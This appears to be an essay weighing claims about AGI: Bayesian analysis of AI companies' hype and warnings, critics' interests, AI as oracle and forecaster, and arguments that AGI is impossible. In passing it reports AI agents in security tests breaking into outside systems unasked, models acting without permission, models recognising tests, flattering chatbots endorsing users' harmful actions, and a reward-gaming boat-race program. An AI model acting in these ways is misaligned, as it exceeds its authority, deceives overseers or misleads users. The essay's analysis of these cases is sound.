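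Belief in future AGI can be reasonable even though AGI doesn't exist yet and so can't have caused that belief. An astronomer's prediction of next year's eclipse is reasonable because it is based on the motions of the Earth and Moon, which will also produce the eclipse. The equivalent test for AGI is whether forecasters respond to the things that would bring it about. A researcher who expected little from language models and changed her mind as they improved passes this test, but a publicist who would make the same forecast about any product does not.

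The better version of the critics' argument is therefore that AI companies would say AGI is near whether or not it was, so their claims are weak evidence that it is.

### What an interested party's word is worth

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability, shows how weak. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that someone who has not yet heard from the companies gives a 20% chance that AGI is near. If it is near, the companies will say so with probability 0.95. If it isn't, they will still say so with probability 0.8, because they need investors. After hearing the companies' claim, the listener should put the chance that AGI is near at:

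(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.83 ≈ 23%

The companies' word has raised the estimate by three points. Their announcements are about 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 0.95 divided by 0.8). A ratio of 1 would leave the estimate unchanged, and the estimate would fall only if companies were more likely to announce AGI when it was not coming than when it was. A motive to exaggerate doesn't have that effect, so it weakens the testimony without refuting the claim.

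With the same numbers, silence from the companies would be more informative than a claim that AGI is near. They keep quiet 5% of the time if AGI is near and 20% of the time if it isn't, so silence would lower the estimated chance that it is near from 20% to about 6%. If five companies made the claim independently, the estimate would rise to 37%. But companies that share incentives, hire each other's staff and answer each other's announcements are not independent, so the fifth announcement may add almost nothing.

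Actions can be stronger evidence than words. If someone gives up a large sum of money, and this is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the same 20% probability rises to about 43%. The size of the cost matters less than whether someone who didn't believe the claim would have been less willing to pay it. Lavish product launches are expensive but give investors no evidence that a product is good, because companies hold them for bad products too.

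### Are warnings of danger a form of advertising?

AI companies and their employees also warn that AI could kill everyone. Critics say even these warnings help sell AI, because only a very powerful product could be so dangerous. Columbia Journalism Review reported an earlier version of this charge, that industry leaders exaggerate the threat to look both all-powerful and responsible.

Emily Bender makes the charge most bluntly. In a November interview, she said yes when asked whether the apocalyptic warnings were an economic strategy (El Español, *Emily Bender, experta en IA*, 2026). In her view, people who predict doom and people who predict paradise tell the same story, that all-powerful machines are inevitable and close, so customers had better buy soon. Later that month, as Anthropic's shares began trading on Wall Street, she called on regulators to attend to present harms to workers,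 the environment, education and healthcare (KIRO 7, *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage*, 2026).

Lee Vinsel's idea of criti-hype targets critics who believe a company's boasts and turn them into warnings, so it doesn't require anyone to be insincere. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* describes how the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow took up the term. Doctorow mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg sells to investors, meaning the overblown claim that Meta can make people buy almost anything. Critics who warn that Facebook controls minds are supporting that claim.

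In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus argues that people who warned that AGI was imminent wanted to slow AI down, but gave the companies "essentially free publicity" and persuaded Washington that language models were vital to national survival. He suggests that this hype was "perhaps" part of the reason Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, reacted so aggressively when Dario Amodei resisted the use of Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for drones with no human in control. Hegseth then signed a contract with Sam Altman instead. Marcus has no way to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of products that millions of people were using.

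Even if Marcus is right about the consequences, the warnings could be true. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Einstein was right that such a bomb was possible, even though the letter helped to start the American programme that built one six years later.

The science writer Philip Ball was more concerned with whose views journalists trust. In Prospect in autumn 2026, he complained that they hardly asked where the alarming claims came from and assumed that the people making the technology must know best. He quoted Bender's objection to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", meaning that reporters believe insiders, whether excited or frightened, and ignore outside critics or label them sceptics. Ball agrees that AI already does harm and could do much more in the wrong hands. He also thinks that technology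 company heads have come to believe their own myth, so his criticism can hold even if they are sincere.

Bender is right that training a model doesn't make someone an expert on how armies, hospitals or parliaments will respond to it. But insiders do know more than outsiders about how an unreleased model behaved in recent tests. To use that knowledge without deferring to it, an interviewer can ask what they saw rather than how likely they think extinction is.

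### What the warnings cost

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September 2026 is hard to explain if the warnings are advertising, because he gave up shares in the company by leaving. Coxon, then 27, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay for six before they own their shares, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety had presumably kept theirs. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* argued that a warning is harder to dismiss when someone gives up real money to make it.

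Coxon's sacrifice was incomplete, because he still held shares in OpenAI, and he also became famous. But someone who expected AI to keep making everyone rich would have had good reason to wait two more months, so the act is strong evidence that he meant what he said.

His resignation may be much weaker evidence that he is right than that he is truly worried. Suppose, again for illustration, that a researcher who is truly worried is nine times as likely to resign like this as one who isn't, and that 60% of such researchers would be worried if the danger were real and 40% if it were not. The resignation is then only about 1.4 times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises a 20% estimate of the probability of danger to 26%.

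That 40% represents people whose worry doesn't come from the evidence, and Coxon's biography gives some support for including it. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and spent his early twenties among London's "rationalists", an online-based community much concerned with AI. But it also reports that he was not especially vocal about safety at OpenAI, and that a friend failed to talk him out of training models. He says that AI then advanced in mathematics much faster than he had expected, so his alarm seems to have grown partly in response to what the systems could do.

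Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private, as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. If true, this is the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts. Outsiders have only his word for the private conversations, but companies have played down danger before. An ITWeb opinion article hostile to talk of superintelligence cites the tobacco industry's campaign against public health measures and an oil company whose public statements contradicted its own climate projections. The article uses these cases to warn against letting an industry shape its own regulation, but they also show companies hiding known risks rather than inventing them.

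Two senior Anthropic researchers backed Coxon and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). They gave up less by speaking than they would have by resigning. But Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which a company preparing to sell shares would be unlikely to want to advertise.

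The companies' actions are harder to interpret. As Nolan reports, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. A pause slows a company down in a close race, but it also makes the company look responsible while it prepares to sell shares, and OpenAI began training a model much stronger than GPT-6 Astra on 28 August. Public calls for the whole industry to slow down required even less sacrifice, because the leaders stay in front if every company slows down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made one shortly before Coxon resigned, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*.

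A company would give up more if it shelved a finished model because it had exceeded its authorised limits in internal tests. The company would lose sales and perhaps its lead over rivals, though it would also avoid liability for a product that might not follow customers' instructions. The decision would be good evidence that the model was faulty but much weaker evidence that it was extraordinarily intelligent, since less capable models can also exceed their limits.

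Some warnings came from people with little to sell. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture, decades before anyone could profit from saying so, that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe from advances in AI. The survey was run before ChatGPT started the present boom, but fewer than one in five of the researchers contacted replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to answer. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that made modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. He called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". Hinton no longer has an employer to promote, but his own discoveries look more important the more powerful AI turns out to be. These people could all be wrong, but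 the desire to sell a product doesn't explain their worry.

### Break-ins by AI agents

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents undergoing security tests had entered outside organisations' computer systems. Marks stressed that nobody had asked the agents to do this. Anthropic disclosed its fourth such incident in the week Coxon resigned. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, the testers had mistakenly left the systems connected to the internet, and the company blamed reckless reasoning by its models.

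Riemer and Peter see the Hugging Face break-in as a security failure rather than an awakening, and the ITWeb article extends that view to agents in general. People give a system its permissions, leave passwords where it can find them and supervise it badly. When they then say it has "gone rogue", they blame their own failure on a machine with a will of its own, and nobody has to take responsibility.

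Poor security and alarming behaviour can both help explain the break-ins, since poor security can account for how the agents got in without explaining why they tried. The break-ins showed that agents could get into real systems and sometimes did so unasked. This counts against the idea that they are harmless text generators, and it supports the modest warning that companies can't yet keep their agents within limits.

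It does little to support claims of superintelligence, because human hackers of ordinary ability break into badly protected systems all the time. Treating it as a security failure is not very reassuring either, since a company that fails to contain today's agents may also fail to contain stronger ones.

The disclosures are also weak evidence about what the companies believe. When the victim of a break-in is another organisation, the company may be unable to keep it quiet, so an embarrassing admission may not be a sign of sincerity.

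### What the critics have at stake

People who want AI development to go faster also dismiss Coxon. The Hindustan Times reports that they see his exit as part of a coordinated plot to bring in global rules that would favour the biggest companies, and that they point to the groups that amplified his posts, some of which have funders connected to effective altruism. Bender says that warnings of doom help companies sell AI, while these opponents say that the warnings help to restrict it. Both accounts could be partly true, because a large company might want both customers and rules that hamper its rivals. But if people can explain the same warning by such different motives, a motive is clearly too easy to find to tell us much about whether the warning is true.

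The critics have interests too. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026), a reading list for people anxious about AI doom, opens with Bender and Hanna's own book. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting language models. Jensen Huang condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible, but his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI runs on, and rules that slowed AI down would hurt its sales. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises Vinsel's criticism of academics who denounce the harms of technology and then study the latest hyped invention instead of anything already in wide use. His criticism suggests that critics can also depend on hype for their subjects.

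If Bender would call the danger imaginary whether or not it was real, then by the same reasoning her saying so is weak evidence. But the companies have much more at stake. Before Anthropic listed its shares, Nolan reported that its valuation could approach $2 trillion, far more than a book could earn in royalties. A bigger incentive makes someone more likely to make a claim even if it is false. A fair reader will therefore discount the companies' claims more heavily, while recognizing that the critics have interests too.

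Both sides make arguments that can be judged regardless of who makes them. Bender and Hanna say that the evidence for the doom scenarios is thin or non-existent, a claim anyone can check by examining that evidence. An article in New Lines Magazine describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 122-chapter Harry Potter fan fiction and the nightmares that one thought experiment caused on his forum, but says that none of this is a reason to dismiss him.

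### Claims that can't be proved wrong

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1934 that a theory is scientific only if some observation could in principle refute it. "Someone will eventually build AGI" doesn't meet this standard, because however long people wait, it might still happen later. That doesn't make the claim false, but its supporters can't cite the absence of a refutation as evidence for it.

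The complaint is fair when someone counts every outcome as confirmation. This violates Bayes' rule, which requires an estimate made before the evidence arrives to equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome is. In the earlier example, there was an 83% chance of hearing the companies' claim, which raised the estimate from 20% to 23%, and a 17% chance of silence, which would have lowered it to 6%. The weighted average is 20%. A person who becomes more confident in AGI when a model succeeds must therefore become less confident when it fails, though perhaps by a different amount. The same applies to critics. If they treat staying at an AI company as greed, resigning as a publicity stunt, a pause as public relations and carrying on as recklessness, then nothing could refute their theory that it is all marketing.

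A date makes a forecast testable only if the rest of the claim is clear. In March 2026, Hendrix played a clip of Elon Musk saying that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year and would be "no later than next year" (*How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, 2026). That sets a deadline of 2027, but "smarter" could mean better at mathematics or better at running a household, and AI could achieve the first without the second. To make the forecast testable, Musk would have to name the tasks and conditions, give a probability, say what result would lower it, and let someone else judge the outcome.

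A deadline alone does little to make a warning of extinction testable. If Hubinger's estimate is exactly a 10% risk over a decade, it implies a 90% chance that humanity survives, while someone who sees no danger puts that chance at 100%. Surviving the decade would therefore favour the sceptic by a likelihood ratio of only 10 to 9, and if humanity died out, nobody would be left to settle the argument. People who give such warnings also need to predict things that would happen sooner. Coxon has made one claim of this kind, telling Mills that today's models can recognise when someone is testing them. Researchers can check this by giving a model a mixture of tests and real tasks and seeing whether it behaves differently on the two.

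## Should AI systems be trusted as oracles?

Most people use AI as a source of answers, and they have to decide how far to believe it. The problem dates back to the first chatbot, ELIZA, which the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, a role Weizenbaum chose because therapists can reflect a statement back to a patient without knowing anything about the subject. The program looked for a keyword in each typed sentence, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a stock reply, so that "It seems that you hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you?" If it found no keyword, it made a neutral remark or went back to an earlier topic.

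In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists suggested that a computer could treat several hundred patients an hour. ELIZA still fools some people. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and a program, then said which was the person. They picked ELIZA 23% of the time and GPT-4.5, instructed to play a character, 73% of the time.

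Unlike ELIZA, which had no knowledge to defer to, today's systems are often right. People therefore have better reason to trust them, but they also get less practice at noticing when they shouldn't.

### The oracle critique

Keane and Shapiro (2023), in *Deus ex machina*, compared chatbots with divination, such as reading animals' entrails for messages from the gods. On the Indonesian island of Sumba, traditionalists use divination for moral and political troubles but not for ordinary farming questions. They don't try to explain how it works, which Keane and Shapiro thought was part of its power. A chatbot is similarly opaque, seems to know more than any person could, and replies as if there were only one answer. Keane and Shapiro feared that users would let chatbots make their moral decisions, and that swindlers would build "godbots" that gave self-serving orders in a god's voice. Some apps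 that spoke as Krishna had already advised killing unbelievers.

Mystery can add to a system's authority even when the system works. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) gave that name to a way of talking about deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. People present such a system as magical because nobody can fully explain its results, and as exact because it supposedly detects patterns that reveal who someone really is. Its makers can then claim credit for its accuracy but avoid blame because its workings are mysterious. One of the paper's cases is the attempt to infer sexual orientation from photographs. Wang and Kosinski (2018) reported that their classifier, given one picture of a gay man and one of a straight man, picked out the gay man 81% of the time. Picking gay men out of a crowd is much harder because most of the men are straight, so even a small error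 rate among them produces many false identifications.

Scientists can defer to AI too. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) identified four roles that the scientific literature hopes AI will fill. One of these, the Oracle, would read more papers than any human could, summarise them and propose hypotheses. They warned that three illusions could result. Researchers may overestimate how deeply they understand something, think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools, or wrongly believe that the tools are objective. More accurate models wouldn't remove these illusions, because each is a mistake that people make about their own understanding.

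There is now some evidence that AI use is associated with narrower research. Qianyue Hao and colleagues compared 41 million papers and reported in *Nature* in 2026 that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% smaller. The comparison can't show that AI caused either difference, since ambitious scientists in data-rich fields may adopt it first.

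Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford and the author of *Prophecy* (2026), focuses more on what predictions do to people. She tells of an astrologer whom King Louis XI planned to have thrown from a window. Asked how long he would live, the astrologer said that he would die three days before the king, and Louis let him go. In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, Véliz argues that many predictions are similar "power plays in disguise". In the interview *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), she drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a speech act, an utterance that does something instead of describing something. A credit agency that says a country is heading for trouble frightens investors away and so helps cause the trouble.

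The danger of deferring to an AI system depends largely on whether anyone can check its answers, and how soon. A programmer can run code today, but a forecaster has to wait for the outcome, and there may never be a way to test advice about how to live.

### Code, proofs and facts

A formal proof is the clearest case where nobody needs to trust AI as an oracle. Readers of the Riemann proof could run a checker instead of trusting Claude. The checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the axioms and definitions, so a person still has to read the formal statement and make sure it matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem.

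Automatic tests can miss problems in code written by AI. In 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of open-source software to review changes written by AI agents that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half. A program can also run normally with a security flaw until someone attacks it. In 2025 the security company Veracode found that models introduced a known type of security flaw in 45% of its coding tasks.

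Factual answers are also easy to check in principle, but people ask a chatbot to avoid looking things up. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and a serious problem with sources in 31%. Keane and Shapiro's complaint that chatbots won't reveal their sources is out of date, since many now do. But a reader who doesn't open a link may be trusting a page that doesn't support the answer.

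Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people questions to answer with the help of a language model, and varied whether its answers came with explanations or sources. Explanations made people rely more on the model, whether its answer was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when they also saw sources, or when the explanation contradicted itself.

A good system doesn't guarantee good decisions, either. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people using their usual methods. Those using the models often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several.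 A model's exam score would not have revealed this problem. The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

### Are language models indifferent to truth?

Véliz calls language models "the ultimate bullshitters" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of people who speak without concern for the truth. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter may not know or care what it is. Many philosophers apply the term to language models, according to the University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit*. Véliz adds that models "don't know what they don't know", unlike Socrates, who was wise because he understood the limits of his knowledge.

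The best reply is that a source can be reliable without caring about truth. People trust a thermometer because its reading changes with the temperature. It is more useful to ask whether a model's answers and stated confidence change with the facts.

The probabilities that large language models assign to their answers match their accuracy to a considerable extent. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% chance turn out to be right, and likewise for every other percentage. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI reported a year later that GPT-4 was well calibrated before the training that turned it into a chatbot and much less so afterwards. Some of the false confidence in what chatbots say therefore comes from that training.

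Adam Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), blamed the way developers score models. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model with even a 10% chance of being right does better by guessing than by admitting ignorance. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

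p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs three points, and guessing pays only for a model that is more than 75% sure.

OpenAI compared two small models on a test of obscure facts. The older one, o4-mini, answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one declined to answer 52% of the questions, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Its accuracy was no higher, but it gave about a third as many wrong answers. Véliz's claim about Socratic ignorance is too strong, because developers can train a model to recognise some of what it doesn't know.

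Her claim that companies design models to please is better supported. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

Users also struggle to tell when a model is unsure. In experiments published in 2025 by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, people read a model's answers with its usual explanations and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. They overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no better. People's judgements improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, which the usual wording had hidden.

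### Forecasts

Véliz says that a prediction can never be a fact, because the future doesn't exist yet. In *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (The Philosopher, 2026), Martin Cohen objects that two and two will still make four tomorrow and the sun will rise in the east. Philosophers have argued about this since Aristotle asked whether it is already true that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. We can score a forecast without settling the question, because we only compare it with what happened after the deadline has passed.

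The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters, the people with the best records in past tournaments, averaged 0.081 on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test after adjusting for difficulty, while the best language model scored 0.101. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that by July 2026 the institute's analysis suggested AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters.

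Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, has compared AI programs with its best human forecasters. Early in 2025, when OpenAI's o1 was among the strongest models, the professionals won easily. Wilson and Bash analysed that round and concluded that the choice of underlying model mattered most and that clever prompting added little. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) expected AI to outperform its professionals by the middle of 2027. In the tournament then under way, 173 programs forecast 297 questions, and the professionals stayed ahead by a much smaller margin. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the top programs average scores between roughly 13 and 19, each with an uncertainty of about 8.5 points, so their order is weak evidence of which was best.

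On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, who predicted such things as whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. The best programs come from small firms that add research tools and extra data to a commercial language model, and sometimes have several models debate a question.

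The win doesn't prove that AI forecasts better than the best people. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches, because the cup isn't a strict contest between matched sides. He also reports that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident. But he has changed his mind since a year earlier, when he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He thinks AI makes up for weaker judgement with speed. Preseen's program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

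Trading profits are a less reliable guide. One of Preseen's developers reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and people hear about such gains because they are the largest. Preseen did not finish in the cup's top five, while FutureSearch, which came fifth, had made 6% on $100,000 since June.

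People can question these programs' answers, so the programs aren't oracles in that sense. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system how likely it was that American respiratory infections would halve by 2040. Within about five minutes it answered 7% and gave reasons, including the more than 200 viruses that cause colds and the lack of routine national data on them. This is close to what Keane and Shapiro asked for, since the program gave a probability and evidence that a reader could dispute.

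An AI forecaster's record on short-term questions is still limited evidence for its answer about 2040. If infections don't halve, that outcome will barely help us tell a good estimate of 7% from a bad one of 2%. Policy questions are even harder to score because they are often conditional. If a city asks what would happen to crime if it cut police funding and then leaves the funding alone, nobody can check the answer. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions and found it significantly worse than on ordinary ones. A government that hires an AI forecaster because of its tournament record may therefore be relying on it for a kind of answer that the record doesn't cover.

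### Predicting a person's life

Predicting one person's future has gone much worse than predicting public events. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict how life would turn out for children in 4,242 American families. They had 12,942 variables from surveys between the child's birth and age nine. The organisers held back six outcomes from age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, and whether it had been evicted and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken job training. The teams saw these outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers used the rest to score their predictions with

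R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average).

An R² score is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for guessing the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² is based on squared errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than that of guessing the average. Many teams used advanced machine learning, but the best of them did only slightly better than a simple statistical model with four variables that sociologists had chosen in advance.

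More data has improved predictions of some outcomes. Savcisens and colleagues (2023) trained a model called life2vec on the work and health records of millions of Danes and predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. It scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, about 11% better than existing methods. Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the Fragile Families households to find out why prediction had failed. Some causes were things the surveys hadn't measured, and others were events after the children turned nine, which no earlier survey could have recorded. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins", language models supplied with a person's earlier survey answers, and tested them in 19 studies. The twins' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with those of the people they imitated.

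These results undermine the people who sell such predictions more than they support Véliz's theory of control. She says that when people become predictable, it is a sign of manipulation and tyranny, "not a sign of knowledge". Her extreme example is a prisoner, whose location tomorrow is easy to predict because someone has locked him up.

Part of Véliz's argument is mathematically sound. Let p be the published probability of an event, and f(p) its actual probability once people have reacted to the forecast. The forecast is accurate if f(p) = p. Suppose that a bank has a 5% chance of failing if nobody predicts trouble, and that each percentage point of predicted risk scares away enough depositors to raise the actual risk by 0.9 of a point. Then f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p, and the only accurate forecast is 50%. An agency that published this figure for many such banks would be perfectly calibrated, but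 it would also have caused nine-tenths of the failures. So accuracy alone can't show that a forecaster has discovered something. Reactions can also make a prediction false. Véliz describes how Muhammad Ali's prediction that he would easily beat Joe Frazier in 1971 spurred Frazier to win.

Keeping the forecast secret separates the two explanations, because a prediction that nobody hears can't affect the result. The Danish researchers predicted deaths that had already happened, so they could not have controlled the outcomes. AI's tournament record is even stronger evidence against Véliz's claim that predictions about people become more accurate because someone is determining what they will do. Between early 2025 and September 2026, programs became much better at predicting what governments and voters would do, but nobody gained that much more control over them in those eighteen months. People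 can also be highly predictable while acting freely, like a woman who chooses to visit her mother every Sunday.

Véliz's argument is strongest where an institution acts on its predictions. When a bank refuses a loan because a program predicts default, the prediction harms the applicant even if it is wrong. He can't disprove it by repaying the loan, and the bank's repayment records will cover only the people it accepted. In 2020, when the pandemic closed British schools, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to assign grades for A-levels, the exams that decide university places, and lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had recommended. Students protested, as Véliz recalled to McBrien and colleagues, and the government gave way. The protests succeeded partly because many students had received their results on the same day and could compare them, which people refused loans one at a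 time can't do.

She doesn't reject prediction altogether. She checks a weather app every day and praises AI that predicts which molecules might make good antibiotics, because researchers then test those molecules in a laboratory.

### Moral advice

Keane was particularly interested in AskDelphi, an app that gave moral verdicts based on many people's reactions to dilemmas. In the University of Michigan's *Are you there, AI?* he said that its answers were decisive and ignored complications. He also warned that a large crowd can seem to represent humanity when it doesn't. More than a million people played the Moral Machine, an online game about whom a self-driving car should spare, but they were overwhelmingly men under 35.

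People do follow this sort of advice. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT several times whether it was right to sacrifice one life to save five, and its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. They showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers, and the participants' judgements shifted towards the advice even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without it. Newer models can be inconsistent too. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues reported in 2025 that most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so the models' advice could change when the researchers reworded the question.

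A defender can reply that moral advice comes with reasons, and people can judge those reasons even when no experiment can settle the question. AI does well by that standard. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas as slightly more moral, thoughtful and trustworthy than that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column. Someone who wants help thinking could ask an AI for the best case on each side and debate them before deciding, as the Athenians debated Delphi's answer.

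But people may rate advice highly because it suits them. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or harming someone. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted that model more and were more inclined to use it again.

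## Is general machine intelligence impossible or incoherent?

Some critics argue that AGI will never exist. If they are right, nobody needs to weigh forecasts of it or ask who profits from them. Critics have raised four kinds of objection. The first is that the idea of AGI contradicts itself, like a square circle. The second is that the idea makes sense but physics rules it out, as it does a perpetual-motion machine. The third is that AGI is possible in principle but would take far too long, like trying every key to a modern cipher, which would take longer than the age of the universe. The fourth is that the method is wrong. In an early critique of AI, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus remarked that climbing a tree is a bad way to reach the moon. Only this last objection allows that AGI might be built another way.

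### Mueller's three fallacies

Milton Mueller argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that AGI is incoherent, an unscientific myth resting on three fallacies. The first is the belief that a machine could have a general intelligence like a person's. The second is anthropomorphism, which here means attributing desires and an instinct for self-preservation to machines. The third is the belief that superior calculation would give a machine unlimited power over physical resources and human institutions. His research group, the Internet Governance Project, had announced an earlier version in *Did AGI write this paper* (2024) as an answer to people who fear that AGI will wipe out humanity.

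The second and third points are objections to those fears more than to AGI. A system could meet OpenAI's economic definition of AGI without having any desires or any power beyond what its owners gave it. Not all of the fears depend on desires, either. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game. The program went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A similar fault in a more capable system could do harm whether or not the system had desires.

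The charge of incoherence therefore depends on the first fallacy, and on what "general" means. In December 2025 Yann LeCun said there was no such thing as general intelligence, because human abilities are highly specialised. Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The "no free lunch" theorem in machine learning shows that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem, so a universal learner can't exist. But most of those problems have no pattern to learn, and people can't solve them either. A machine could match people across the work they do without being universal.

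An essayist for The Hinternet, an online magazine, withdrew part of a similar argument after readers objected. He had called AGI impossible because he took it to mean a system that can already do every intellectual task a human can, including speaking Karakalpak, a language of Uzbekistan, and the private dialects that couples invent. He then accepted that AGI's defenders mean a system that could learn such things when it encountered them. He still objects that they count office workers' tasks as intelligence but not those of a healer in Madagascar. This objection is a good reason to doubt that AGI would capture everything people do, but not that it could do office work.

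Mueller doesn't identify any task at which machines must fail, so nothing AI has done counts against his argument. But his point about power is relevant to how quickly AI could transform society, because a machine that can design a factory still needs someone to supply the land, money and permits.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist and AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, gave an early version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

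1. Nobody can construct a mathematical model of how people behave in conversation.
2. Computers can only run mathematical models, so no program can reproduce that behaviour.
3. An AGI would have to reproduce it.
4. Therefore there can be no AGI.

The first premise rests on Landgrebe and Smith's view of people as complex systems, which keep evolving, exchange energy with their surroundings, respond to context and have no fixed set of possible states. Their *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) relies mostly on the claim that such systems are not ergodic. A process is ergodic if following a single case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once.

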